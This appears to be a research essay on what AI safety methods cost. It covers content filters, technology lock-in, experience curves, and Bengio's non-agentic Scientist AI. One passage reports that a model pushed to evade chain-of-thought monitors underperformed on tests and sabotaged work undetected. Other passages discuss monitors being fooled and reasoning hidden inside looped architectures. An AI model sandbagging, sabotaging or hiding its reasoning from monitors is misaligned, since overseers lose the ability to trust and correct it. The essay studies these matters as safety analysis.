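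Unintentional mistakes by AI systems could be even more dangerous. According to *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), much alignment research involves judgements that are hard to check, so AI systems could produce convincing work with serious errors that neither people nor other AI systems notice. Developers would then be confident in an unsafe model, and the measured cost of alignment would fall even though its true cost had not.

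### Costs that return with new models

A safety method can also lose its value when developers change how they build models. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, reasoning training raised the share of harmful answers from 17% to 60%, so the developer would have had to make the model safe again. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, may be a more important example.

Many reasoning models write out their steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers can have another AI system check this text for signs of deception or sabotage. The method is attractive partly because the models already produce the text.

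OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is harder to monitor in this way than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes and is less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI pushed it to evade monitors, it could underperform on tests without being caught and sometimes carried out sabotage unnoticed. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* reports that Astra's technical report called this a "substantial decrease" in monitorability.

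Astra was safer in other respects. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, it received about half as many warnings for serious misbehaviour as Sol. It also handled unsafe requests better while refusing fewer harmless ones. But its chain of thought is less informative and costs as much to read as before, so the same level of assurance has become more expensive. OpenAI now also monitors all external use in which Astra operates software tools, and says this has a "significant compute cost".

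The model's design could raise the cost further. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped transformers, which pass information through the same layers several times and so can do more reasoning without writing it down. Several safety experts were less worried about Astra itself than about competitors copying the technique and extending it until people could no longer read any of a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo urged OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry-wide standard for readable reasoning.

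If looped models turn out to be much more efficient, a developer that keeps its model's reasoning readable will have to give up that advantage, so its alignment tax will rise even if its own costs do not.

### Why the evidence favours add-ons

The only large fall in cost with reasonably comparable figures is for an add-on, Anthropic's filters. Researchers could build and test several versions quickly, which also helped make solar panels cheaper. Progress on Claude also supplied better small models and the activations that the probe reads. A rebuilt design benefits less from either. Sparse models are still far more expensive than ordinary ones, Steerling-8B has no earlier version to compare with, and the costs of Scientist AI are still mostly forecasts.

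Rebuilt designs may still become cheaper, since they are newer and far fewer people have tried to make them efficient. But the fall in the cost of filters is weak evidence that they will, because a developer can't replace a whole model with a cheap probe.

The fall in overhead from 23.7% to 1% isn't even good evidence for an experience curve in filters. The overhead halved about 4.6 times. If the number of conversations screened doubled five times in between, the learning rate was 47%, but if it doubled ten times, the rate was 27%. An experience curve can be drawn through any two such points, so the fit doesn't show whether experience contributed to the fall.

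Two data points also give only one past change to forecast from. With only one change, the formula that Lafond and colleagues used gives a five-year forecast a standard error about 5.5 times the size of a typical year's random fluctuation. One change is also not enough to estimate the size of that fluctuation.

The cause of the fall is another reason for caution. Anthropic saved a lot of compute by replacing a small AI model with a probe that uses almost none, but it can make that replacement only once. Even another 24-fold reduction in overhead would now save less than one percentage point.

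Published figures may also overstate how quickly safety is getting cheaper, because a company has more reason to advertise a large saving than an increase. Anthropic published percentages for its cheaper filters, whereas OpenAI's overview of Astra gives no figure for the cost of its additional monitoring.

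## Lock-in and competition with a rival that also improves

In most of the cost examples so far, the rival's price stayed fixed while the safer design caught up. But real AI agents keep improving, and they have far more customers and researchers than non-agentic systems do. If a technology improves with use, an early lead can widen until even a superior alternative can't compete.

### How an early lead can settle the outcome

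In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), the economist W. Brian Arthur modelled a market in which buyers choose, one after another, between two technologies, A and B. Half the buyers naturally prefer A and half prefer B, and they arrive in random order. Each purchase makes the chosen technology slightly better for later buyers, for example because its makers gain experience.

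Puffert's encyclopedia article *Path Dependence* illustrates the model with numbers. Before anyone has bought either technology, a buyer who prefers A values it at 10 and B at 8, while a buyer who prefers B values it at 10 and A at 8. Every ten purchases of a technology add 1 to its value for everyone.

At first all buyers choose their favourite, so A's lead over B rises and falls at random, like the number of heads minus tails in a series of coin tosses. But once A is more than 20 purchases ahead, its extra improvements are worth more than 2 points, and even buyers who naturally prefer B choose A. A's lead then grows with every purchase. On average, one technology gets this far ahead after about 440 purchases, and it is equally likely to be A or B.

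A small subsidy can have a large effect if it comes early. If a government buys ten units of B before anyone else arrives, B's chance of winning rises from 50% to about 74%. If the government waits until A is 100 purchases ahead, then to get a buyer to choose B it has to offer 8 points if the buyer prefers B and 12 if the buyer prefers A, and a smaller offer changes nothing. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), an earlier version of the paper, therefore advised governments with a clear favourite to support it at the outset. It warned that a late subsidy tends either to have no effect or, if large enough, to drive out the dominant technology.

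The winner can also be the worse technology. Suppose all buyers agree that A is worth 10 at first and gains 1 point with every ten purchases, while B is worth 4 at first and gains 3 points with every ten. After 90 purchases of each, A would be worth 19 and B 31. But the first buyer chooses A because it is worth more, and that purchase raises A's value for the next buyer, so nobody ever buys B.

In Arthur's model, buyers can't wait for a technology to improve, and no company owns either technology or sets its price. The basic version also assumes that improvements never run out. If they level off, both technologies can survive. Arthur left open in 1983 whether real markets behave this way.

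### The light-water reactor

Nuclear power is one of the main historical examples of lock-in. Most nuclear power stations use light-water reactors, in which ordinary water cools the core and slows the neutrons that sustain the reaction. But in the first years of civilian nuclear power, gas-cooled reactors seemed likely to dominate, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Pressuring light water*.

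Cowan's *Nuclear Power Reactors* (1990) attributes the success of light water reactors largely to the US Navy, which adopted the design early and developed it heavily for submarines. When a civilian market emerged, light water had a large head start, and by the time competing designs were ready it was entrenched. A navy choosing a submarine engine has little reason to consider which design will later produce the safest or cheapest electricity on land.

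The main alternatives included reactors that use heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen. Gans, drawing on Cowan, says that heavy-water reactors initially had lower running costs and were probably safer. Canada developed them, but private companies elsewhere mostly followed the navy's choice. An AI design could spread similarly if it suited early customers who wanted software written quickly, and other companies then used it for work where failures would be more dangerous.

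We can't be sure that the world chose the wrong reactor. The competing designs never had the same investment or years of use, so nobody knows what they would have cost or how many accidents they would have had. Light-water reactors also don't fit Arthur's model perfectly, because American plants became more expensive as companies built more of them. The design's advantage therefore presumably came from accumulated engineering knowledge, trained staff and established suppliers.

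### The case against harmful lock-in

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis think harmful lock-in is much rarer than Arthur's model implies. *Path Dependence, Lock-in, and History* (1995), their paper on the subject, distinguishes three ways in which past choices can shape present ones. Some past choices persist without making anyone worse off. Others turn out badly, but nobody could have known better at the time, or fixing them would cost more than it gained. In the third kind, people could have foreseen the bad outcome and avoided it at a reasonable cost. Puffert writes that Liebowitz and Margolis said nobody had demonstrated a real example of this third kind.

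They think such mistakes are rare because someone can usually profit from preventing them. In the example where B starts at 4, a company that owned B could pay early buyers to choose it. The first buyer would need a payment of 6 points, but the payments would shrink as B improved and stop after 20 sales, at a total cost of 63 points. After 90 sales, B would be worth 31 while the unused A was still worth 10, so the company could charge up to 21 points more than A's price.

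The two sides have argued most about the QWERTY keyboard. Arthur cited a report that typists were 35% faster on Dvorak, a rival layout introduced in the 1930s. Liebowitz and Margolis showed that claims of a dramatic advantage rested on dubious experiments, and cited ergonomic studies that found an advantage of 2–6% at most. QWERTY is therefore weak evidence of a costly mistake, though Puffert notes that Liebowitz and Margolis never addressed one influential explanation of how it first became dominant, that typing schools happened to teach it.

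Margolis and Liebowitz (1998) concluded that claims of lock-in to inferior technology had no empirical support in private markets, but that less was known about other settings. The reactor case is less vulnerable to this criticism because a navy made the crucial early choice. Puffert's main reply is that people often can't foresee how a new technology will develop, so buyers may settle on A, and B's owner may not invest in improving B, because neither knows how good B would become.

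AI poses a further problem for their argument. The owner of B can recover its early losses only if later customers will pay more for a better product. If a safer design is better mainly because it reduces the risk to strangers, customers have little reason to pay extra, so no company can profit from ending the lock-in. Customers can often switch between AI suppliers quite easily, so lock-in is weaker for them than for developers, who have built their software, data and training methods around the existing design.

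### The hardware lottery

A design can also win because it suits the hardware and software that researchers already have, whether or not it is better than the alternatives. Hooker (2020) calls this the "hardware lottery" in a paper of the same name.

Her main example is the neural network, the basis of nearly all modern AI. Researchers had most of the necessary algorithms by the end of the 1980s but did not widely accept deep networks (those with many layers) until the 2010s. These networks require huge numbers of matrix multiplications, which ordinary processors handled badly. Programming languages were another obstacle, because the two most popular in AI, LISP and Prolog, were designed for a rival approach based on logical rules.

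The breakthrough came in the 2000s, when researchers started to train neural networks on graphics chips, which companies had developed for video games and films. These chips do many simple calculations at once. In 2012, Google researchers used 16,000 processor cores to train a network to recognise cats. A year later, another group solved the same problem with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

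Chip companies have since designed specialised hardware for neural networks, which makes unusual designs more expensive by comparison. Hooker describes a 2019 study of capsule networks, an alternative image-recognition method meant to cope better with rotated objects. The networks ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on the specialised chips that most researchers use. She accepts that it's hard to know whether any particular idea would have succeeded on different hardware.

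The sparse language models that researchers built to make AI easier to understand have this problem because current chips work best when most connections are active. Hooker expected chips to become better suited to sparse networks within a few generations, because companies could also use sparsity to save money. Five years later, Gao and colleagues still listed software for sparse connections among the improvements their models needed. Scientist AI should have less of a disadvantage if LawZero builds it from ordinary neural networks.

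A government could pay for a chip that suits a safer design. Hooker cites a 2019 estimate that a new chip typically cost $30–80 million and took two to three years to develop, and reports that a chip is worth making only if its use will last more than three years. The cost is small compared with what large AI companies spend, but the developer would need to be confident that researchers would still want the same design when the chip was ready.

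### Catching up with a moving target

The experience curve shows how far a safer design is from parity when its rival improves too. Let X_s be the cumulative output of the safer design and X_u that of the less safe one. The first units cost a_s and a_u, and b is the exponent of the curve. If both designs have the same exponent, the cost of the safer design relative to its rival is

c_s / c_u = (a_s · X_s^(−b)) / (a_u · X_u^(−b)) = (a_s / a_u) · (X_u / X_s)^b

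If the cumulative output of both designs grows by the same percentage, X_u / X_s stays the same and so does the relative cost. The safer design's relative cost falls only if its cumulative output grows by a larger percentage than its rival's.

In the earlier example, with a fourfold cost gap, a 20% learning rate and a rival whose cost stayed fixed, the safer design's cumulative output had to rise 74-fold. If the rival's cumulative output instead grows 32-fold in five years, its cost falls by two thirds. To match it by then, the safer design's cumulative output must grow 32 × 74, or about 2,400-fold, which means doubling roughly every five months. If it grows only 74-fold, the safer design will cost what the rival costs today, which will be about three times the rival's cost in five years.

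The same fourfold cost gap is much easier to close if it comes from inexperience. Suppose the first unit of each design cost the same, and the rival is cheaper now only because its cumulative output is 74 times as large. The safer design then reaches cost parity when its cumulative output equals the rival's. But if their outputs are already equal and the safer design still costs four times as much, its cumulative output must reach 74 times the rival's, or nearly 99% of their combined total. A subsidy might be enough to equalize output, but a 74-fold lead would probably require a ban on most use of the rival.

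An add-on safeguard follows different arithmetic. Suppose an agent costs 1 and the safeguard costs 3, so the combination also starts at four times the cost of the agent alone. If the safeguard's cumulative output doubles k more times than the agent's, the relative cost is

1 + 3 · 0.8^k

The table compares the two cases when the agent's cumulative output grows 32-fold, which is five doublings. The second column is k, the number of doublings beyond the agent's five.

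| Growth in output of the safer design or safeguard | Extra doublings | Relative cost of a replacement | Relative cost of an agent with a safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −5 | 12.2 | 10.2 |
| 32-fold | 0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 256-fold | 3 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| 2,400-fold | 6.2 | 1.0 | 1.75 |
| 33,000-fold | 10 | 0.4 | 1.3 |

When the replacement costs the same as its rival, the safeguard still adds 75% to the cost of the agent. Further experience reduces this added cost but never eliminates it, because customers pay for the safeguard on top of the agent. A replacement, however, can become cheaper than its rival.

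A safeguard can also gain only a limited number of extra doublings, at least if each agent needs one copy. If developers have so far fitted it to one agent in 74, fitting it to every new agent would eventually give it 6.2 more doublings than the agents. After that, safeguards and agents increase at the same rate.

However, real safeguards can start with a much smaller added cost than the 300% in the example. Anthropic's filter initially added 23.7% to the cost of running Claude, and at a 20% learning rate, 6.2 extra doublings would cut that to about 6%. A safeguard also doesn't have to win customers away from agents, because its sales can grow along with theirs.

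For some customers, the relative cost matters less as both designs get cheaper. If a company earns $10 from each task, and a safer design costs $4 per task while its rival costs $1, the difference may decide which one the company buys. If the costs fall to 4 cents and 1 cent, the ratio is the same, but the company could easily ignore the 3-cent difference.

### Spillovers in both directions

Spending on agents also lowers the cost of a non-agentic design that uses the same chips, data and architecture. Research that produces better predictors can also produce better agents, because an agent has to predict what its actions will do. The formula leaves out both effects because it treats the two designs as separate technologies.

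We can include this in the example by assuming that 10% of each design's experience also counts as experience for the other. If the safer design is four times as expensive only because the rival has 74 times the cumulative production, this spillover makes it only about twice as expensive, because the safer design gains far more experience from the spillover than the rival does.

This spillover helps a safer design that is merely behind, but it prevents one that is inherently four times as expensive from reaching cost parity through production alone. For every ten units of the safer design that a government buys, the rival gains as much experience as it would from making one unit of its own. As a result, the safer design will cost at least 1.9 times as much as its rival, however many units the government buys.

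Work on safer designs can also spill over to agents and increase the danger. An agent that plans poorly alone might become much more capable if it could use a non-agentic system to forecast the results of different plans. A government that paid for excellent predictors and let anyone use them could end up subsidising the agents it was trying to replace.

Some spillovers from predictors to agents would reduce risk, such as a method of detecting deception that worked on both. Funders could favour such methods, along with research on problems specific to non-agentic systems, such as how to keep a predictor from developing goals. Research that makes predictions more accurate is harder to confine to the safer design. Developers could restrict access to their best predictors, but they would have fewer customers and gain experience more slowly.

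### The shortage of time

Solar power had decades to catch up. Cumulative shipments of solar modules doubled ten times in 22 years, or about once every 26 months. At that pace, the safer design in the example would take almost 14 years to gain the 6.2 doublings it needs, even if its rival stopped improving. Solar power also competed mainly with coal and gas, which were mature technologies.

AI agents are improving much faster than that. The research organisation METR measures the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete half the time, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR estimated that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) puts the doubling time at roughly four months. At the slower of these rates, a design a year behind competes with agents that can handle tasks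 eight times as long. These figures measure capability, so they can't go straight into the cost formula, but they show how quickly a safer design could become obsolete while its developers were still making it cheaper.

OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, about 18 months later. The output of a safer design would have to double roughly every three months to gain 6.2 doublings in that time, even if its rival did not improve. A new chip for an unusual design would probably not be ready in time.

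OpenAI could miss its target, and other forecasts leave much more time. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports a median expert forecast of 2050 for AI that outperforms the great majority of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming this happens before 2100. That milestone is more demanding than an automated researcher. If the dangerous systems are also more than twenty years away, a transition as slow as solar power's could be fast enough.

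Software can spread faster than solar panels, so a safer design that people wanted could gain users very quickly. The research needed to make it competitive would take longer, though AI systems could help with that if developers prioritized the safer design over agents. Add-ons need less time. Anthropic, for example, made its filters much cheaper in about a year.

Limits that slowed the growth of agents would also give a safer design more time to catch up. If the cumulative output of agents grew fourfold in five years instead of 32-fold, the output of the safer design would have to grow about 300-fold to reach parity, rather than 2,400-fold. But the limits would have to cover most of the developers competing with the safer design, since agents from other developers would keep getting cheaper.

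## Whether neglect keeps non-agentic AI uncompetitive

Nobody yet knows whether non-agentic AI lags behind agents because developers have little experience with it or because it is inherently weaker. The gap would be much easier to close if inexperience is the cause. Supporters of non-agentic designs mainly blame neglect, while sceptics think agents are inherently better and that companies therefore have good reason to build them.

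### How expectations could keep predictors weak

According to the neglect argument, researchers and companies expect systems that only predict to be less useful than agents, so few of them work on such systems. Predictors therefore stay less useful, which seems to confirm the expectation. In Arthur's model of lock-in, a technology first needs a lead in sales, but in the neglect argument a shared expectation is enough.

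A simple game shows how this could happen. Two developers, A and B, already sell agents, and each decides whether to add a team that works on predictors. The table gives invented yearly profits in billions of dollars, with A's profit first.

| | B builds only agents | B adds a predictor team |
|---|---|---|
| A builds only agents | 10, 10 | 11, 9 |
| A adds a predictor team | 9, 11 | 12, 12 |

A developer that starts a team alone loses $1 billion, because the team is too small to produce a good product and the rival wins customers in the meantime. If both start teams, each can build on what the other publishes, and predictors become worth selling. Neither developer then wants to close its team, because its profit would fall from $12 billion to $11 billion.

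The situation is therefore stable if both developers build only agents, and also if both have predictor teams. Which one happens depends on what each developer expects the other to do. A should start a team only if it thinks B is more than 50% likely to do the same. A grant of slightly over $1 billion to either developer would lead both to start teams, because once the recipient had one, the other would want one too.

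Sceptics could accept every number in this table except those in the bottom right corner. If predictors turn out less valuable even after serious work, each developer might earn 10.5 there instead of 12. A developer that closed its team would then raise its profit from 10.5 to 11, so building only agents would be the only stable outcome, and developers would close their teams once any grants ended.

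Companies build mostly agents in both versions of the game, so their behaviour is weak evidence of which version is right. We need evidence about the technology itself.

### The case that agents are inherently better

In the 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern made one of the best-known arguments against non-agentic designs. A tool AI calculates an answer, such as a driving route, and leaves people to act on it. Gwern argues that agents will beat tools commercially and will also be more intelligent.

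The commercial argument is partly about speed, since human approval limits output more as AI gets faster. If an AI system takes nine minutes over a task and a person takes one minute to approve the result, removing the approval step raises output by only 11%. Once the AI takes one minute, removing that step doubles output.

People may also stop adding anything useful. Gwern's example is a form of chess in which players choose moves with a computer's help. Human judgement improved the results at first, but from about 2007 human mistakes, including misclicks, increasingly decided games.

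The argument about intelligence is that an agent can do whatever a tool does, because it can always choose not to act, and can do better whenever acting helps. Gwern adds that the agent must have had enough data to learn when acting is pointless. But the argument compares the best possible agent with the best possible tool, and doesn't show how large the difference is or what resources are needed to achieve it.

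Gwern's more practical point is that a system learns faster if it can choose what to learn from. An experiment that concentrates on whatever is hardest to estimate can be at least 50% more efficient than one that spreads its effort evenly. Similarly, an AI system could pick the most useful training examples, decide how long to think about a question, or adjust its own design.

Many of these choices happen inside a computer and don't require goals in the outside world. For example, Gwern counts a network's attention mechanism as a kind of action, but ordinary text predictors already use attention. The argument is stronger when a system has to act on the world to get information, such as by running a laboratory experiment or trying out unfamiliar software.

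Gwern expects people to choose agents unless they are considerably worse, though regulation or fear of disasters could slow this down. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, agrees that companies build agents because users want them. It also claims that AI systems tend to become more driven as developers train them to be more effective. If so, even a well-funded predictor might become agentic.

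### How much of the work prediction does

The computer scientist Boaz Barak replied to Gwern when GPT-3.5 was a recent model. He accepts that agents are useful and that companies will build them, but he expects agents and tools to specialise rather than compete. He thinks training on fixed data is the most efficient way to turn computing power into intelligence. He compares the text predictor inside GPT-3.5 to a forklift that does the heavy lifting, and says that 99.9% of the computing power used to build the model went into the predictor and the rest into turning it into a chatbot.

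Gwern partly agrees, calling reinforcement learning a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch but the least bad way to learn to control something complex.

If most of an agent's intelligence comes from prediction, non-agentic designs are closer to competitive than their sales suggest, because developers already know how to train a predictor, which is the expensive part. But Barak's figure also supports the sceptics' case. If a predictor costs $1 billion to train and turning it into an agent costs another $1 million, most companies that own a predictor will spend the extra million. The figure is out of date, because developers now use much more computing power for reinforcement learning.

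### How Scientist AI is meant to work

Scientist AI would keep the predictor but change how it learns. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the design in detail.

Software first labels the training text. If a website says that the Earth is flat, the system learns only that a certain author wrote this on a certain date. Direct measurements, proofs and program outputs are labelled as facts. In a spring 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, Bengio said that engineers could label a whole database at once, without checking every sentence.

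A neural network then learns to estimate the probability that one statement is true, given others. When it learns that someone made a claim, it must also estimate the probability that the claim is true. A component called the Explainer suggests possible explanations, and the network estimates how likely each one is.

For example, a company announces that its new drug works. The predictor had given the drug a 30% chance of working. If the company would make this claim about 95% of drugs that work and 80% of drugs that don't, the announcement should raise the probability only to 34%. An independent trial then also finds that the drug works. If such trials get this result for 80% of drugs that work and 5% of those that don't, the probability rises to 89%. A model that merely imitated people might repeat the company's claim.

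Training must also satisfy what Bengio and colleagues call consequence invariance. Developers may reward the predictor for explaining a fixed set of past data, but never for what happens after someone uses its answers. Bengio told Wiblin that a system rewarded for its future accuracy could gain by making the world easier to predict, or by misleading people into giving it more computing power. Developers can add later events to the data for a new training run, but they cannot use them to choose between versions of the current predictor.

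When someone asks a question, separate software acts as a guardrail. It asks the predictor how likely a specified harm would be if the system released the answer and if it withheld it. The software compares these probabilities as log-odds, where the log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)), and withholds the answer if

log-odds of harm if released − log-odds of harm if withheld ≥ α

People choose the threshold α. If releasing an answer raises the chance of harm from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, the difference is about 2.3 on a natural-log scale, so a threshold of 1 would block the answer. The same check could block dangerous actions by an ordinary agent, and LawZero plans to develop this use first.

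The final step is to build an agent around the predictor. *AI Safety* (2026) describes an external program, called a scaffold, that receives a goal, makes a plan and proposes actions, such as installing a software update. The predictor estimates whether each action would achieve the goal and whether it would cause harm. The agent's goals are then in the scaffold, which people can inspect, and the predictor has no goals of its own.

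### What LawZero's safety argument covers

Bengio and colleagues report no experiments. Their main result is an upper limit on the chance that training produces a predictor that is dangerous even behind its guardrail:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

When randomly initialised networks are grouped by how well they score on the training objective, R is the largest share of dangerous networks in any group. C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

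They expect R to be tiny because the harms they consider require many coordinated mistakes. In one example, the predictor checks a mental-health chatbot's messages and would have to misjudge 10,000 of them in the same direction to cause the harm. If each mistake had a 1% chance and all were independent, the chance of making all 10,000 would be 1 in 10^20,000.

Bengio and colleagues say this number is only illustrative, and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. But mistakes often have a common cause. If one flaw caused all 10,000 mistakes and occurred in 1 in 10,000 networks of some group, R would be at least 1 in 10,000. Nobody can calculate R or C directly in practice, so the theorem shows what researchers would need to establish about a real system, but not that the system is safe.

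The argument also covers only hidden goals inside the predictor, not deliberate misuse, honest mistakes or the safety of agents built on top of it. Small risks could add up too. If 20 answers each raised the log-odds of harm by 0.5 and their effects accumulated, they would multiply the odds by about 22,000, even though each answer stayed below a threshold of 1. The argument therefore requires either an assumption that the total risk stays acceptable or a check by developers.

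The paper's claims about accuracy depend on ever more data and computing power, and it lists requirements for the labelling software but doesn't provide the software. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announces the paper, says there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety, meaning that the same honesty should make a predictor both more accurate and less likely to deceive. Such a predictor could still cost more, or do less, than an agent.

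### What Scientist AI might cost

Bengio told Wiblin that Scientist AI can use the same neural networks, training techniques and raw text as existing models, with changes only to the training objective and data format. Improvements that companies develop for agents, such as better memory, should therefore work for Scientist AI too, and he doesn't expect its cost to be much different.

Bengio also thinks his non-agentic design might be more capable than an ordinary model. It has to divide its reasoning into statements whose probabilities are consistent with each other, whereas an ordinary model can write a plausible argument that doesn't support its answer. It should also cope better with unfamiliar situations, because it looks for causes that stay the same when circumstances change. These predictions are reasonable, but Bengio had no comparison of finished systems to support them.

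A company can't get the full benefit by modifying a model it already owns, because the mathematical guarantees require training from scratch. Bengio thinks further training with the new objective would still probably make an existing model more honest.

Wiblin suggested that using Scientist AI to monitor an agent would roughly double the computing cost, since a developer would have to build two equally capable models. Bengio largely agreed. Elsewhere in the interview, he said that a guardrail needs less computing power than an agent because it specialises in predicting harm. But he also warned that an agent could find loopholes in a less intelligent monitor, so a cheaper guardrail might offer less protection.

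Scientist AI could also be expensive to run. The predictor can answer immediately or average over several explanations, which should be more reliable but takes more computation. If a scaffold compares ten possible actions, estimates the chances of success and harm for each, and averages each estimate over five explanations, it needs at least 100 evaluations per step. Training the network to suggest good actions directly could avoid much of this computation. Existing agents also do a lot of computation before they act, so nobody will know which design is cheaper to run until someone has built both.

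### Why companies have not adopted it

Wiblin objected that AI companies would be putting more money and people into Scientist AI if it really were more capable. Bengio replied that the companies didn't really understand the proposal, partly because he had not yet published the mathematics. He also said the obstacle was attention rather than money, since competition was so fierce that companies concentrated on small improvements to their current methods.

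Companies have been able to read the mathematics since July 2026, and the longer they ignore it, the less convincing this part of his explanation becomes. None of the largest developers seems to have announced a plan to train a full-scale Scientist AI. But a few months is a short time to change a research programme, and a theoretical paper gives a company little reason to do so.

Leading companies are more likely than struggling ones to neglect a new design, because they have more to lose if it fails. A leader that moved a fifth of its staff to the design might lose $50 billion in value if it failed and gain $100 billion if it worked, so the move would be worthwhile only if the chance of success were above about 33%. For a struggling company with $2 billion to lose and the same $100 billion to gain, the chance would only have to be above about 2%.

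Wiblin made a similar point, and Bengio found it plausible, but neither named a company likely to try. This is some evidence for the sceptics, because it suggests that even companies with little to lose don't think the design is promising. It isn't strong evidence, since Bengio estimates that training a full-scale model from scratch would cost billions of dollars, which a struggling company may not be able to raise. He would prefer a group of governments to pay for it.

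### LawZero's funding

LawZero has had very little money by industry standards. *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio’s research lab seeks money to expand* (Hemmadi, 2026) reports that it raised an initial US$30 million from donors, later won a major grant from the Gates Foundation, and was seeking funds to expand to more than 200 staff. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* puts the initial sum at $40 million, presumably in Canadian dollars.

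In spring 2026, Bengio said that LawZero had raised about US$35 million from philanthropy and was negotiating with governments for much more. Wiblin noted that AI companies were collectively spending hundreds of billions of dollars. Even if they were spending only $200 billion, the amount LawZero had raised would be less than 0.02% of that.

LawZero's resources have since grown. In July, LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing resources from the chip company NVIDIA. In September, Canada and Germany committed C$300 million to LawZero, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI* reports that Canada is providing C$150 million and Germany slightly more, at €100 million. The total is somewhat over US$200 million, or about 0.1% of $200 billion. The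 money will pay for more researchers, an office in Berlin and dedicated computing infrastructure in Canada.

These percentages exaggerate the neglect, because much of the industry's money buys chips and data centres that could run either predictors or agents. A better measure would compare the people and computing power devoted to problems specific to each, but nobody seems to have published one. The imbalance is probably still very large.

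Bengio also wrote an open letter, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), urging employees who care most about safety to quit. If some of them moved to LawZero, its research could speed up, but the companies would lose people who make agents safer.

### Experiments that could settle the question

Money is no longer an obvious obstacle to a first test. Bengio wants to train models with fewer than 10 billion parameters from scratch, using the Scientist AI objective and labelled data. He would then compare their honesty and capability with those of ordinary models of the same size trained on the same text.

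By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of text. A model with 8 billion parameters therefore needs about 5 × 10^22 operations to train on a trillion tokens, which would cost very roughly $100,000 on rented chips. The Explainer and the labelling would add to this, and the engineers' time would probably cost far more. But a shortage of computing power alone doesn't explain why there is no result yet.

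LawZero lists no research comparing Scientist AI with an ordinary model given equal data and computing power. In one listed experiment, ordinary language models could detect when researchers disturbed their internal activations. This result could help explain how models recognise training, but it provides no evidence about the cost of Scientist AI.

Outside work has also been theoretical. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) deals with questions that have several self-consistent answers, such as who will win an election when the forecast persuades people to vote for whichever candidate it names. It presents its approach as a complement to Scientist AI, whose scaffold would have to choose among the answers.

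LawZero also plans a cheaper experiment, in which it would train an existing model further with the new objective. During this training, researchers could see whether the model becomes more honest and whether it loses any ability. Bengio said that in early experiments, scores on standard tests fell after a little further training on anything, probably because developers had trained the models too closely to the tests. Researchers would therefore need to give a second copy the same amount of ordinary training and compare the two.

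Comparing Scientist AI with an ordinary text predictor would measure only the disadvantage of the new labels and objective. Neither system is an agent, so testing Gwern's argument also requires an agent trained with reinforcement learning, using the same data and the same total computing power. The table shows what each side should expect.

| Test | If neglect is the main cause | If agents are inherently better |
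|---|---|---|
| Questions about science and future events | Predictor matches or beats the agent | Agent wins |
| Tasks with many steps, with the predictor in a scaffold | Gap shrinks as researchers improve the predictor | Gap remains despite their work |
| Same comparison at 1, 3 and 10 billion parameters | Gap stays the same or shrinks with size | Gap grows with size |
| Systems choose some of their own training data | Both gain about equally | Agent gains much more |

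A single loss by the predictor would be weak evidence against its design, because developers have spent years refining the methods they use for ordinary models. Researchers would need to spend similar effort tuning each design, then repeat the comparison after more work on the predictor. A tie would be more informative, because the predictor would have matched the ordinary model with less refinement.

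Even a clear win at this size would leave some doubt, because small models are poor at long tasks and an advantage from learning by acting might appear only in much larger ones. But a good small result could persuade funders to pay for a larger test, which would weaken the loop whatever that test found.

### Whether adding agency concedes the sceptics' point

Bengio acknowledged in the interview that the world is demanding agents and that his earlier presentations had focused too much on the non-agentic predictor. LawZero now also plans to develop an agent. This largely concedes Gwern's commercial argument, since people still have to carry out a predictor's advice, even when that advice is better.

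Bengio claims that an agent can get its abilities from a predictor that never learned by pursuing outcomes in the world, so building such an agent doesn't concede the argument about intelligence. If it matched an agent trained by reinforcement learning, that would show that useful agency doesn't require the kind of training he considers most dangerous.

Wiblin asked whether a system like Scientist AI could learn practical skills, since earlier models knew a great deal but struggled to use a web page. Bengio replied that it could study records of what agents did and what happened next. That should help, but Scientist AI would then depend partly on agents to produce its data. In the current design, developers would also have to retrain or fine-tune it to make it permanently retain new experience.

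Gwern's point about choosing data has a better answer, because a system that can estimate probabilities can also calculate how much an experiment would reduce its uncertainty. If two theories are equally likely, an experiment that identifies the right one 90% of the time provides about 0.53 bits of information, while one that does so 60% of the time provides only 0.03. A scaffold could choose the more informative experiment after the guardrail had checked it for danger. However, LawZero's safety argument assumes that nobody has selected the data in a way that steers the predictor towards harm. If the system helps choose the experiments that later versions learn from, developers would have to show that this assumption still holds.

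The scaffold could also bring back some of the dangers of agents. *Tools want to become agents* argues that when someone asks a powerful AI for the best plan, that plan may be to let the AI act, because the AI is itself one of the available resources. An honest predictor could correctly report that giving it more freedom would achieve the user's goal. The guardrail would then have to recognise the risk each time a similar plan came up.

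The proposal therefore includes several products with different strengths.

| Version | Training needed | Covered by the July 2026 safety argument? | Main commercial use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrail made from an existing model | Further training | No | Checking ordinary agents |
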